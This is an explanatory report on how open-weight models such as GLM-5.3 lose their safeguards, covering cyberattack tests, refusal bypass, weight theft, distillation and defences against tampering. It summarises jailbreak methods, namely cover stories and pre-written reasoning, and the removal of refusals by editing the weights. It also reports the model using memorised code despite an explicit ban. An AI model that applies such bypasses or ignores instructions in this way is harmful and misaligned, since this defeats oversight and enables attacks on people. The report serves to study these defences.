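Vonk also describes two less formal trials by Anthropic. In the first, GLM-5.3 worked for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In the second, a smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working exploit in eight hours, a run that would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

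Irregular's scenarios come closer to a complete intrusion. GLM-5.3 had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when an approach failed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three scenarios, in which it broke into internal services, moved between machines and extracted the target data. Irregular had not recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model. Simulations usually lack a security team trying to stop the intruder, so real networks may be harder to break into.

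Scores on tests built from public code may overstate how well a model would do against private software it has never seen. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in publicly available code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on its memory of the code, sometimes for an early clue and sometimes to confirm what it had already found. The model repeatedly did this even when Irregular explicitly banned it. The problem affects comparisons with closed models less, because Irregular had observed the same use of memory in those.

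### Getting past refusals and removing them

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), is most often quoted for its finding that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. That range includes results from both prompting and altering the model.

Vonk reports the results separately, each from 50 runs. GLM-5.3 complied 64% of the time when the researchers gave it a cover story that made the attack sound like an authorised exercise, and 92% of the time when they wrote the start of its reasoning so that it seemed to have agreed already. Only the 100% figure comes from a model whose refusals Anthropic had removed by editing the weights.

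Removing a model's safeguards is permanent, while a misleading prompt has to work again on each request. Everyone who receives a copy of the altered weights benefits from the removal without needing any skill at deceiving the model.

Fasano and colleagues say that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Of the three attacks, Anthropic could try only the cover story on equal terms, because its service doesn't let customers write the model's reasoning or change its weights. The comparison therefore shows the value of keeping control of the weights, but it doesn't show that Claude's trained refusals would survive if someone else had the weights.

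Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing, and it estimates that an experienced team would need about $1,200. The model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards, with no loss of accuracy on science questions.

Running the model costs extra. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary laptop, so most users would have to rent data-centre hardware. But only one person has to pay for the removal, because others can copy the result for free.

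For some kinds of misuse, attackers may hardly need to remove a model's safeguards. The unaltered GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks, and the unaltered GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks. When a model already complies every time, removing its safeguards can't raise the compliance rate, and the safety gap is close to zero. Removal should matter more for openly malicious requests and for sensitive biology, where trained refusals still stop some answers.

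Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own computer, points out that Anthropic's warning can be both sincere and convenient. He also notes that Anthropic describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards" and doesn't mention Z.ai's two-week delay. Z.ai may well have strengthened the refusals in those two weeks, but that did not make them hard to remove. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 readily assists with attacks, so that finding doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

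### How stripped models circulate

Vonk reports that altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Running one requires expensive hardware, but some businesses now sell access to models they host. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a subscription to open-weight models that have had their safeguards removed and run on the seller's computers, so customers need neither the skill to alter a model nor the hardware to run one.

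The stated purposes of this service include testing a company's own defences and producing artificial training data. Security testers do have legitimate uses for a model that won't refuse to write an exploit. The same subscription would suit a criminal, but the requests pass through someone else's computers, and the seller could keep records that the police could demand. A criminal with more money or more caution would have reason to run a private copy.

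Counting altered models online or their downloads would not measure how much harm they do, because hobbyists also remove safeguards to write violent fiction or avoid needless refusals, and researchers remove them to study how refusal works.

### What harm is on record

There is little public evidence of criminals using models whose safeguards have been removed. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described users of Russian-language hacking forums discussing how easily prompts could get past GLM-5.2's refusals. This shows interest in bypassing safeguards, but through prompting rather than altering the model's weights.

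At least one attack has also been reported. In August, researchers at the security company Dream said that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. An agent is software that lets a model take actions such as running programs. Open-source agents can work with closed models as well as open ones, so their use doesn't establish that the attackers ran an open-weight model, still less one with its safeguards removed. Reports of attacks involving "open-source AI" often don't make clear whether the model itself was open. To count a case as harm from removed safeguards, an investigator would need to know which model the attackers ran and whether anyone had altered it.

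Some of the best-documented misuse involves closed models. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two reports in which Anthropic described criminals and spies using its model to carry out much of an attack. Anthropic could write those reports because the requests had passed through its computers.

In October 2026 Nathan Lambert, who wants more investment in open models, argued that little serious harm had been publicly traced to GLM-5.3. This is a fair challenge to people who predicted immediate disaster. But the weights had been public for at most about two months, and serious intrusions can take longer to investigate.

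Tracing harm to a model with its safeguards removed is also difficult. The victim has to detect the attack, and investigators have to work out that the attacker used AI, identify the model and establish that someone had altered it. Then somebody has to publish the findings. The developer of an open model can't help much. SecureWorld's *Alert* points out that when people run GLM-5.2 on their own machines, Z.ai cannot see or log what they do. The public record is therefore likely to show misuse of closed models more fully than misuse of open ones.

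The absence of public attributions is stronger evidence against widespread attacks if each attack is more likely to be attributed, but nobody knows how likely that is. Suppose, for illustration, that each serious attack made with a particular model has a 5% chance of leading to a public attribution. The chance of no attributions would be about 60% after ten attacks (0.95¹⁰) and below 1% after 100. Having no attributions would then be weak evidence against a handful of attacks but strong evidence against hundreds. If the chance of attribution were only 0.5%, there would still be a 61% chance of no attributions after 100 attacks.

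The lack of attributions isn't evidence that hidden misuse is widespread either, because we would see the same lack if there were very little misuse. A general rise in cyberattacks wouldn't prove it, since attackers also use closed models and tools that involve no AI.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Recorded harm provides so little evidence that the argument about releases such as GLM-5.3 is mostly about capability and access. GLM-5.3 adds nothing new compared with the best closed models, which are better at hacking. But Anthropic gives its Mythos models only to vetted organisations, and both CAISI and Anthropic tested the American models with safeguards switched off, in versions the public can't get. GLM-5.3 was a large step up from what an ordinary criminal could previously download, with more than double its predecessor's score on ExploitBench.

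Saxe argues that this kind of access could change how cybercrime works. He says no single task holds criminals back, so a model that merely writes better phishing emails makes little difference. Private agents that help with many tasks could matter more, by letting each criminal supervise several intrusions at once. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, also published a warning about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI, like Anthropic, sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3.

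Others doubt that restricting releases can work for long. A commentary in Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It predicts that models as capable as Mythos 5 will eventually run on desktop computers, and recommends that governments shift effort from guardrails and export bans to securing government and company systems.

Defenders also benefit from open models, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Z.ai says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the widely used Linux operating system. It also offers to scan the code of volunteer-run software projects for bugs. These are the company's own figures, and it has an obvious reason to present the model as useful for defense.

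Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate its July break-in. That case is better evidence because the company was responding to a real attack, made up of tens of thousands of automated actions. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) advises other security teams to set up an open model before they need one. He works at Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, but the problem he describes is real for anyone who needs a model to handle malicious code for their work.

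The lag between closed and open models matters because an attacker can use a newly discovered flaw at once, while a defender has to repair it and install the repair on every affected machine. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models such as GLM-5.3 arrived. By CAISI's and Epoch AI's estimates, such a head start lasts four to seven months. An organisation that takes longer than that to install a repair will still be exposed when attackers can download a model able to exploit the flaw.

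## Stolen weights and copied behaviour

A head start of a few months protects defenders only if attackers can't get hold of the closed models in the meantime. A company can lose control of a closed model without releasing it. A thief may copy the weights and get the entire model. A competitor may also train its own model on the closed model's answers, a technique called distillation, which requires no break-in but copies only some of the model's abilities.

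### What a thief gains

RAND (2024), a US research institute, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies a model's weights avoids such costs. To use the model, the thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to work it out from them. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so the money spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

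Someone who has stolen weights, like someone who downloads an open model, escapes the company's filters and monitoring and can remove the trained refusals. American developers also have versions of their models with the safeguards switched off, such as those that CAISI and Anthropic compared with GLM-5.3, and anyone who stole one of these would have few refusals to remove.

Fewer people would probably have a stolen model than an open one, at least at first. A government that stole it would have good reason to keep it secret, though a criminal might sell or publish it. But the model could be months ahead of anything available for download, and the public might not know it was in circulation.

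### What has been stolen so far

RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, that the developer could not undo. A copy of Meta's first Llama model appeared online in early 2023, when Meta was offering the model only to approved researchers. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that a model circulating online was his company's and said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Both models are now far behind the leading models. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer, because both companies had already given copies to outsiders.

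Thieves have also taken other information from AI companies and their suppliers. Toner (2026), who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, listed several cases in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, none of them involving the theft of weights. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. A former Google employee, Linwei Ding, stole confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. In spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading laboratories.

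Two incidents in autumn 2026 also ended without reported loss of weights. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), and the engineer pleaded not guilty. That month a security start-up, Cathedral, said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic says that Cathedral overstated the risk, though each company benefits from its own account of the breach.

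As of early December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed that anyone had stolen a frontier model's weights from its developer's systems. A theft could still have happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the company may not notice. A spy agency that succeeded would have no reason to announce it.

### How well companies protect their weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, about how to keep model weights safe. The resulting report describes 38 routes to the weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. (Irregular, the security firm that tested GLM-5.3, has a commercial interest in the subject, and its chief executive co-wrote the report.) RAND found evidence that attackers had used most of these routes against real systems. The experts then judged how feasible each route would be for five classes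 of attacker. The scores are rounded averages of their opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes.

RAND matched these attackers with five levels of security. A company at level 1 can fend off amateurs, one at level 3 can resist organised criminals and disloyal staff, and one at level 5 could withstand a state that had made the theft a priority. The laboratories do not say publicly which level they have reached, according to *Security*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website. The speaker estimated that most had roughly finished level 2 and were moving towards level 3, with some perhaps beginning on level 4. If that is still right, a capable and determined state could probably steal a leading model.

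Weights have some properties that help a defender. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so a company has a fair chance of noticing someone trying to copy them out. Few employees need to read the whole file, so the company can keep it in a few places and let staff use the model through software that doesn't allow copying. But the company can't disconnect the computers that hold the weights, because customers need to reach the model online.

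Research know-how is harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, extends the five levels to it. A useful idea may fit in a sentence and leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and the experts consulted for the report rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at levels 4 and 5 may be impossible without government help. The two kinds of theft affect safeguards differently. Stolen know-how helps a rival build a new model with whatever safety training the rival gives it, while stolen weights are a finished model that a thief can use and alter immediately.

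### How distillation copies a model's abilities

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. With enough examples, the student learns some of the teacher's skill at the tasks they cover. The developer can also use the teacher to clean training data or to grade the student's own attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the US government to act against the practice. Distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights, so measures against weight theft don't prevent it.

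Toner told the Senate that developers cannot use distillation to steal an entire model. It lets them speed up or skip some stages of building their own, but they still need computing power, other data and engineering skill.

The student learns only from the examples that its developer collects. A developer who wants a model that programs better asks the teacher for code, so the answers contain few refusals or none, and the developer can discard any that appear. The student can't learn the teacher's filters and monitoring from these answers, because they are separate software. If the student already had safety training, the new training may erode it, as other fine-tuning can. How often the finished model refuses then depends mainly on the safety training its own developer gives it.

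The teacher's safeguards still limit what a distiller can collect. A closed model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen gives the student no such explanation to learn from. General skills are much harder to withhold, because training that improves the student's programming may also improve its ability to hack.

### Evidence that safeguards are lost

Companies whose models are being copied are more confident that the copies lose their safeguards than the experiments justify. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", so dangerous capabilities can spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". The post includes no tests of such models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns more cautiously that distillation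 may let malicious actors copy a model's core capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures".

Several experiments have measured the effect in small models. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained a Llama model on a medical model's answers to harmless questions. The student came close to its teacher at medical reasoning, but it gave unsafe answers to 86% of 50 harmful prompts, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the Llama model before this training. The gap between student and teacher was only ten answers, and the teacher was itself poorly protected. The rise from 46% to 86% is more informative because it suggests that training on harmless answers damaged refusals the Llama model already had.

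Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took small safety-trained models from three families and trained each on harmless material, once with a larger model from the same family as its teacher and once by ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered on the HarmBench benchmark. The ranges cover two ways of formatting the training examples.

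| Student model | Before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 12% to 23% | 30% to 40% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 13% to 20% | 14% to 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18% | 18% to 32% | 18% to 31% |

Distillation weakened refusals in all three model families, but it did clearly more damage than ordinary fine-tuning only in Llama. On a second benchmark, Gemma's rate rose from 16% to as much as 51% after distillation and 53% after fine-tuning. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from further training in general rather than from copying a teacher. The student models also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. Customers of a closed service mostly see only the finished text, so the figures may not apply to the campaigns that American companies describe.

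A third experiment, however, suggests that a teacher's attitude to safety can pass to its students. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of one teacher. When a business goal conflicted with people's safety, one version was more willing to accept the harm and the other more inclined to avoid it. Both answered the same science and general-knowledge questions correctly, and the students' training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. Yet a Qwen student of the cautious teacher avoided the harmful choice in 59% of scenarios, compared with 31% for a student of the other teacher. For students from IBM's Granite family, the figures were 52% and 28%.

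The effect was weaker with a teacher from another family, and the students' refusals of harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. So some of a teacher's caution, or lack of it, can pass to a student through text that never mentions safety, while its refusals do not reliably follow. (Hidden behaviour can pass on too, though students trained only on a teacher's text inherited little of a planted backdoor in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026).)

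These student models each had at most about 8 billion weights. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a copy of a frontier model. Such an experiment would require access to a developer's training data and a lot of computing power.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

American companies began publishing detailed accusations in February 2026. Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude, which it does not sell in China. It attributed the campaigns using technical data about the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, one of the three laboratories. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign it attributes to MiniMax, nearly half of that campaign's traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours. In June, Freifeld (2026) reported a larger accusation in *Anthropic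 says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, based on a letter from Anthropic to two senators.

| Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks |
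| Google | Not named | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign |
| Three US agencies, September | Six Chinese companies | Billions of tokens through millions of requests |

These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how much data a developer needs. CNAS cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the exchanges in Anthropic's February report came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in one stage of training its R1 model. A third of the exchanges would be about 8 to 21 times as large as that dataset, though CNAS describes the difference as "by orders of magnitude". The exchanges were also unevenly split between developers. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of them, which at the same average length would be 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. The figures could represent a substantial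 amount of training data for MiniMax, but they are much weaker evidence of this for DeepSeek.

In April, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop.

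The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the allegations against each company. The agencies say that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026, and that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it obtained by distillation. They say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but do not say that Beijing directed them.

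If the allegation against Z.ai is correct, its models are evidence against the strongest version of Anthropic's warning, because they show that a developer can distil a closed model and still train its own to refuse most harmful requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, and GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful ones before Anthropic altered it. But those refusals offer little protection against deliberate misuse now that Z.ai has published the weights.

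Distillation is also difficult to block. Customers can reach many American models through cloud companies and resellers as well as directly, and CNAS notes that privacy promises to those customers may prevent a developer from seeing how they use its model. The agencies suggest that developers could quietly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that an honest customer under suspicion would then get worse answers without knowing it.

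### How much distillation explains

According to The Next Web, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development of AI, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. But there is little doubt that Chinese developers distil American models, because Chinese researchers have described doing so in their own publications. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. In one paper, researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help build 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), found military researchers doing the same with models from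 OpenAI and Anthropic. These documents do not confirm the number of exchanges that Anthropic or the agencies allege.

Distillation is also legal and common. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, Toner notes, and academics regularly distil commercial models for research. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the American agencies described distillation as a legitimate technique and objected to the fraudulent accounts and the evasion of controls. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, so a customer who does this may be breaking a contract without committing a crime.

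At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They told American officials that they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason why Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main factor. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party came closer to the US official's view, finding that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

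Outsiders can't settle this with the evidence available. CNAS, which favours strong measures, explains that a proper test would involve training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, but this could be because their developers copied those skills or because they concentrated on useful ones.

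How much Chinese progress depends on distillation matters for safety because it affects what a crackdown could achieve. Blocking distillation would delay highly capable open models if it is the main cause of that progress, but they will arrive nearly as soon if it is only one factor among several. CNAS also points out that once one developer has published a model with distilled skills, others can distil from that model freely without contacting an American company.

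### Screening paid fine-tuning services

Casper and colleagues note that customers have also weakened the refusals of closed models through paid fine-tuning services. To help prevent this, the provider can check who the customer is and filter the uploaded examples for harmful content before training begins. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it said it would check customers' examples with its moderation software and with GPT-4.

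Fine-tuning on harmless examples sometimes weakens refusals too, so the provider can't rely only on screening the examples. It can also test the fine-tuned model with harmful requests and, if the model answers too many, give it more safety training or decline to offer it. If these checks miss something, the provider's usual filters and monitoring still apply, and the provider can withdraw the customer's model.

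## Attempts to build safeguards that survive tampering

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't check or withdraw the versions that other people make from them, so any lasting protection has to be built into the weights before release. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the model. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically only aim to make removing them burdensome.

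### Training against simulated attacks

One of the best-known defences, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), prepares a model for fine-tuning attacks by simulating them before release. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. Their training program fine-tunes it as an attacker would, for a few dozen steps (small adjustments of the weights), and checks how dangerous the result is. The program then restores the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the next attack achieves less. It repeats this cycle hundreds of times with different simulated attacks.

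In simplified form, TAR looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

*a* × (average danger after a simulated attack) + *b* × (loss of ordinary ability)

The developer chooses *a* and *b*, which set how much ordinary ability to give up for more resistance. Without the second term, training could satisfy the first by filling the model with noise, which would make it safe but useless.

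The results depended heavily on how the program measured danger. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack, then quickly fell again. They got better results by training the model to stay as uncertain as possible about dangerous text throughout the attack.

The team tested TAR on an 8-billion-weight Llama model with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. After nearly all of these, the model still did little better than guessing on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. However, TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the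 original.

An independent study, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), found TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise, to be less reliable than they had looked. It tested them using only the kinds of attack that their developers claimed they could resist. Repeating an attack with a different random ordering of the training examples was sometimes enough to defeat them. RepNoise's developers had originally tested it without any randomness, so they had in effect seen only one of many possible outcomes. Qi and colleagues also report that TAR's developers claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. In the current version of the TAR paper, which cites this critique, the developers claim resistance to hundreds.

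TAR may also reduce general ability more than its developers found. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the study that got past the safeguards of all 21 models it tested, gave a published TAR model a harder test of general ability. The model scored about 18%, compared with about 45% for the same model without TAR. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

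### Making harmful training backfire

TAR tries to stop harmful fine-tuning from working. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, a defence from Stony Brook University that lets the attacker fine-tune the model but tries to make the result useless. During training, each example pulls the weights in the direction that most reduces the model's error on that example (the negative gradient). SEAM trains the model until harmful and ordinary examples pull in opposite directions. Fine-tuning the model to give better harmful answers then also makes it worse at everything else.

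SEAM minimises a sum with three parts:

*L* = *L*(unlearn) + α *L*(refuse) + β sim(*g*(harmful), *g*(ordinary))

The last part is the trap, which measures the similarity of the two gradients, from 1 when they point the same way to −1 when they are opposed. The first part makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, so the attacker needs more training to reverse this and damages the model more in the process. The middle part trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps it stable, and α and β set the balance between the parts. When Wang and colleagues left out the last part, tampered models kept their general ability, so the trap seems to cause the collapse.

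SEAM impairs ordinary use far less than TAR does. It lowered a Llama model's average score on four general tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%, and customers could still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks. Weak attacks left the model mostly harmless, while the strongest pushed its average general score below 30%, close to guessing on some tests. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model became noticeably harmful and remained useful, and none of the attacks in their main comparison met both conditions.

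The term "self-destructive" is an overstatement, however. An attacker who ruins a copy of the model loses only a training run, because they still have the original file and can try a different approach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed to preserve the model's abilities might get around the trap, although SEAM withstood the few such attacks they tried. They lacked the computing power to test very large models.

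### Deleting knowledge after training

Refusals fail partly because the model still contains the knowledge it refuses to share. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge after pretraining. The developer collects two sets of text, one on the subject the model should forget and another on what it should retain. Training then disrupts how the model processes the first set, for example by pushing its internal activity towards random noise, while preserving its performance on the second.

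Tamirisa and colleagues compared TAR with a widely used unlearning method, RMU. The table gives accuracy on the three parts of WMDP, where guessing would score 25%. The figures after tampering are averages over all the attacks.

| Subject | Original model | RMU, before and after tampering | TAR, before and after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% |
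| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% |

RMU, an unlearning method, brought all three scores close to the level of guessing while lowering the general knowledge score by less than two points. A short period of fine-tuning then restored most of the knowledge that RMU had appeared to remove.

The attackers in this comparison often trained on material about the forgotten subject, so they might have taught the model that subject again. An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes that explanation unlikely. The researchers started with models in which a related method, circuit breaking, had suppressed knowledge relevant to biological threats. When they fine-tuned these models on general text unrelated to biology, the suppression quickly wore off. That text can't have taught the models about pathogens, so the knowledge must still have been there.

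Test scores can also mislead developers into thinking that unlearning has worked. Qi and colleagues found that accuracy on the WMDP benchmark was sometimes unrelated to whether a model had lost a category of weapons knowledge.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

If a model can't reliably forget dangerous material, the alternative is to leave that material out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, tested this by pretraining several models. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens of text. The team trained some on the full dataset and others on a version with material on biological threats filtered out.

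The filter began with a list of telltale terms. In the strictest version, the team dropped every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining data. In a milder version, the team used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

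The filtered models showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. On a version of the WMDP biology questions that prevents a model from comparing the possible answers, they did no better than chance. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning, which undid circuit breaking, left them unchanged.

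O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. The researchers expect the main obstacle to be getting good training material. WMDP and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Text that could teach a model to help with an actual weapon would be harder to get, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

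Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information it receives later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models did well, as the unfiltered ones did. This matters because many products let a model search the web or read a user's files. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. The researchers reply that someone who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model may add little. That argument is fair for a small model answering quiz questions, but weaker for a more capable model that could explain a difficult paper and help the reader apply it.

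The team also tried training the models on false information about biological threats. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the threat questions, perhaps because the false texts still made them more familiar with biology.

In *Fool's Gold*, Microsoft researcher Russinovich (2026) trains a model to refuse normally but give fluent, wrong answers if someone removes the refusals. In tests on eight models, 51% to 90% of answers to hazardous requests contained a flaw that would make them fail. The defence depends on the attacker being unable to tell which answers are wrong. An attacker could check the answers against a reliable source or, without one, ask the same question many times and look for agreement. On one model, 64 attempts per request recovered a fully usable answer for 8.3% of requests, and the rate was considerably higher on some other models.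 Russinovich leaves open how to make sure that the wrong answers are themselves safe.

### Which subjects suit filtering

Biology may be close to the best case for filtering training data. The dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts and techniques, which O'Brien and colleagues think a model learns from a small share of its training documents. A developer can remove those documents without making the model worse at law or programming. Filtering mainly makes the model less useful to biologists with legitimate questions. Casper and colleagues note that the filter also removed many harmless documents.

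Filtering training data is much less effective at preventing harmful behaviour than at keeping facts out of a model. Some developers have tried safety-focused pretraining, which removes or reduces toxic and harmful text so that the model learns better conduct from the start. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained this way did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model needs no specialised knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a bad request, so removing a small body of text would not prevent either. A model may even need some exposure to harmful material to recognise and reject it.

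Cybersecurity is harder to safeguard than biology because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. A programmer has to understand how a flaw works to repair it, which is also the first step in exploiting it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem. A filter strict enough to stop a model from writing exploits would probably also make it worse at reviewing code and analysing attacks.

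An attacker would also find it easier to restore what a filter had removed. Public code and descriptions of past flaws are plentiful, and a computer can automatically check whether an exploit works, so the attacker has a ready way to train the model. Nothing comparable exists for most laboratory work. TAR's low cybersecurity scores are weak evidence of safety because they come from multiple-choice questions. A model could fail those and still work out an attack using its general programming skill.

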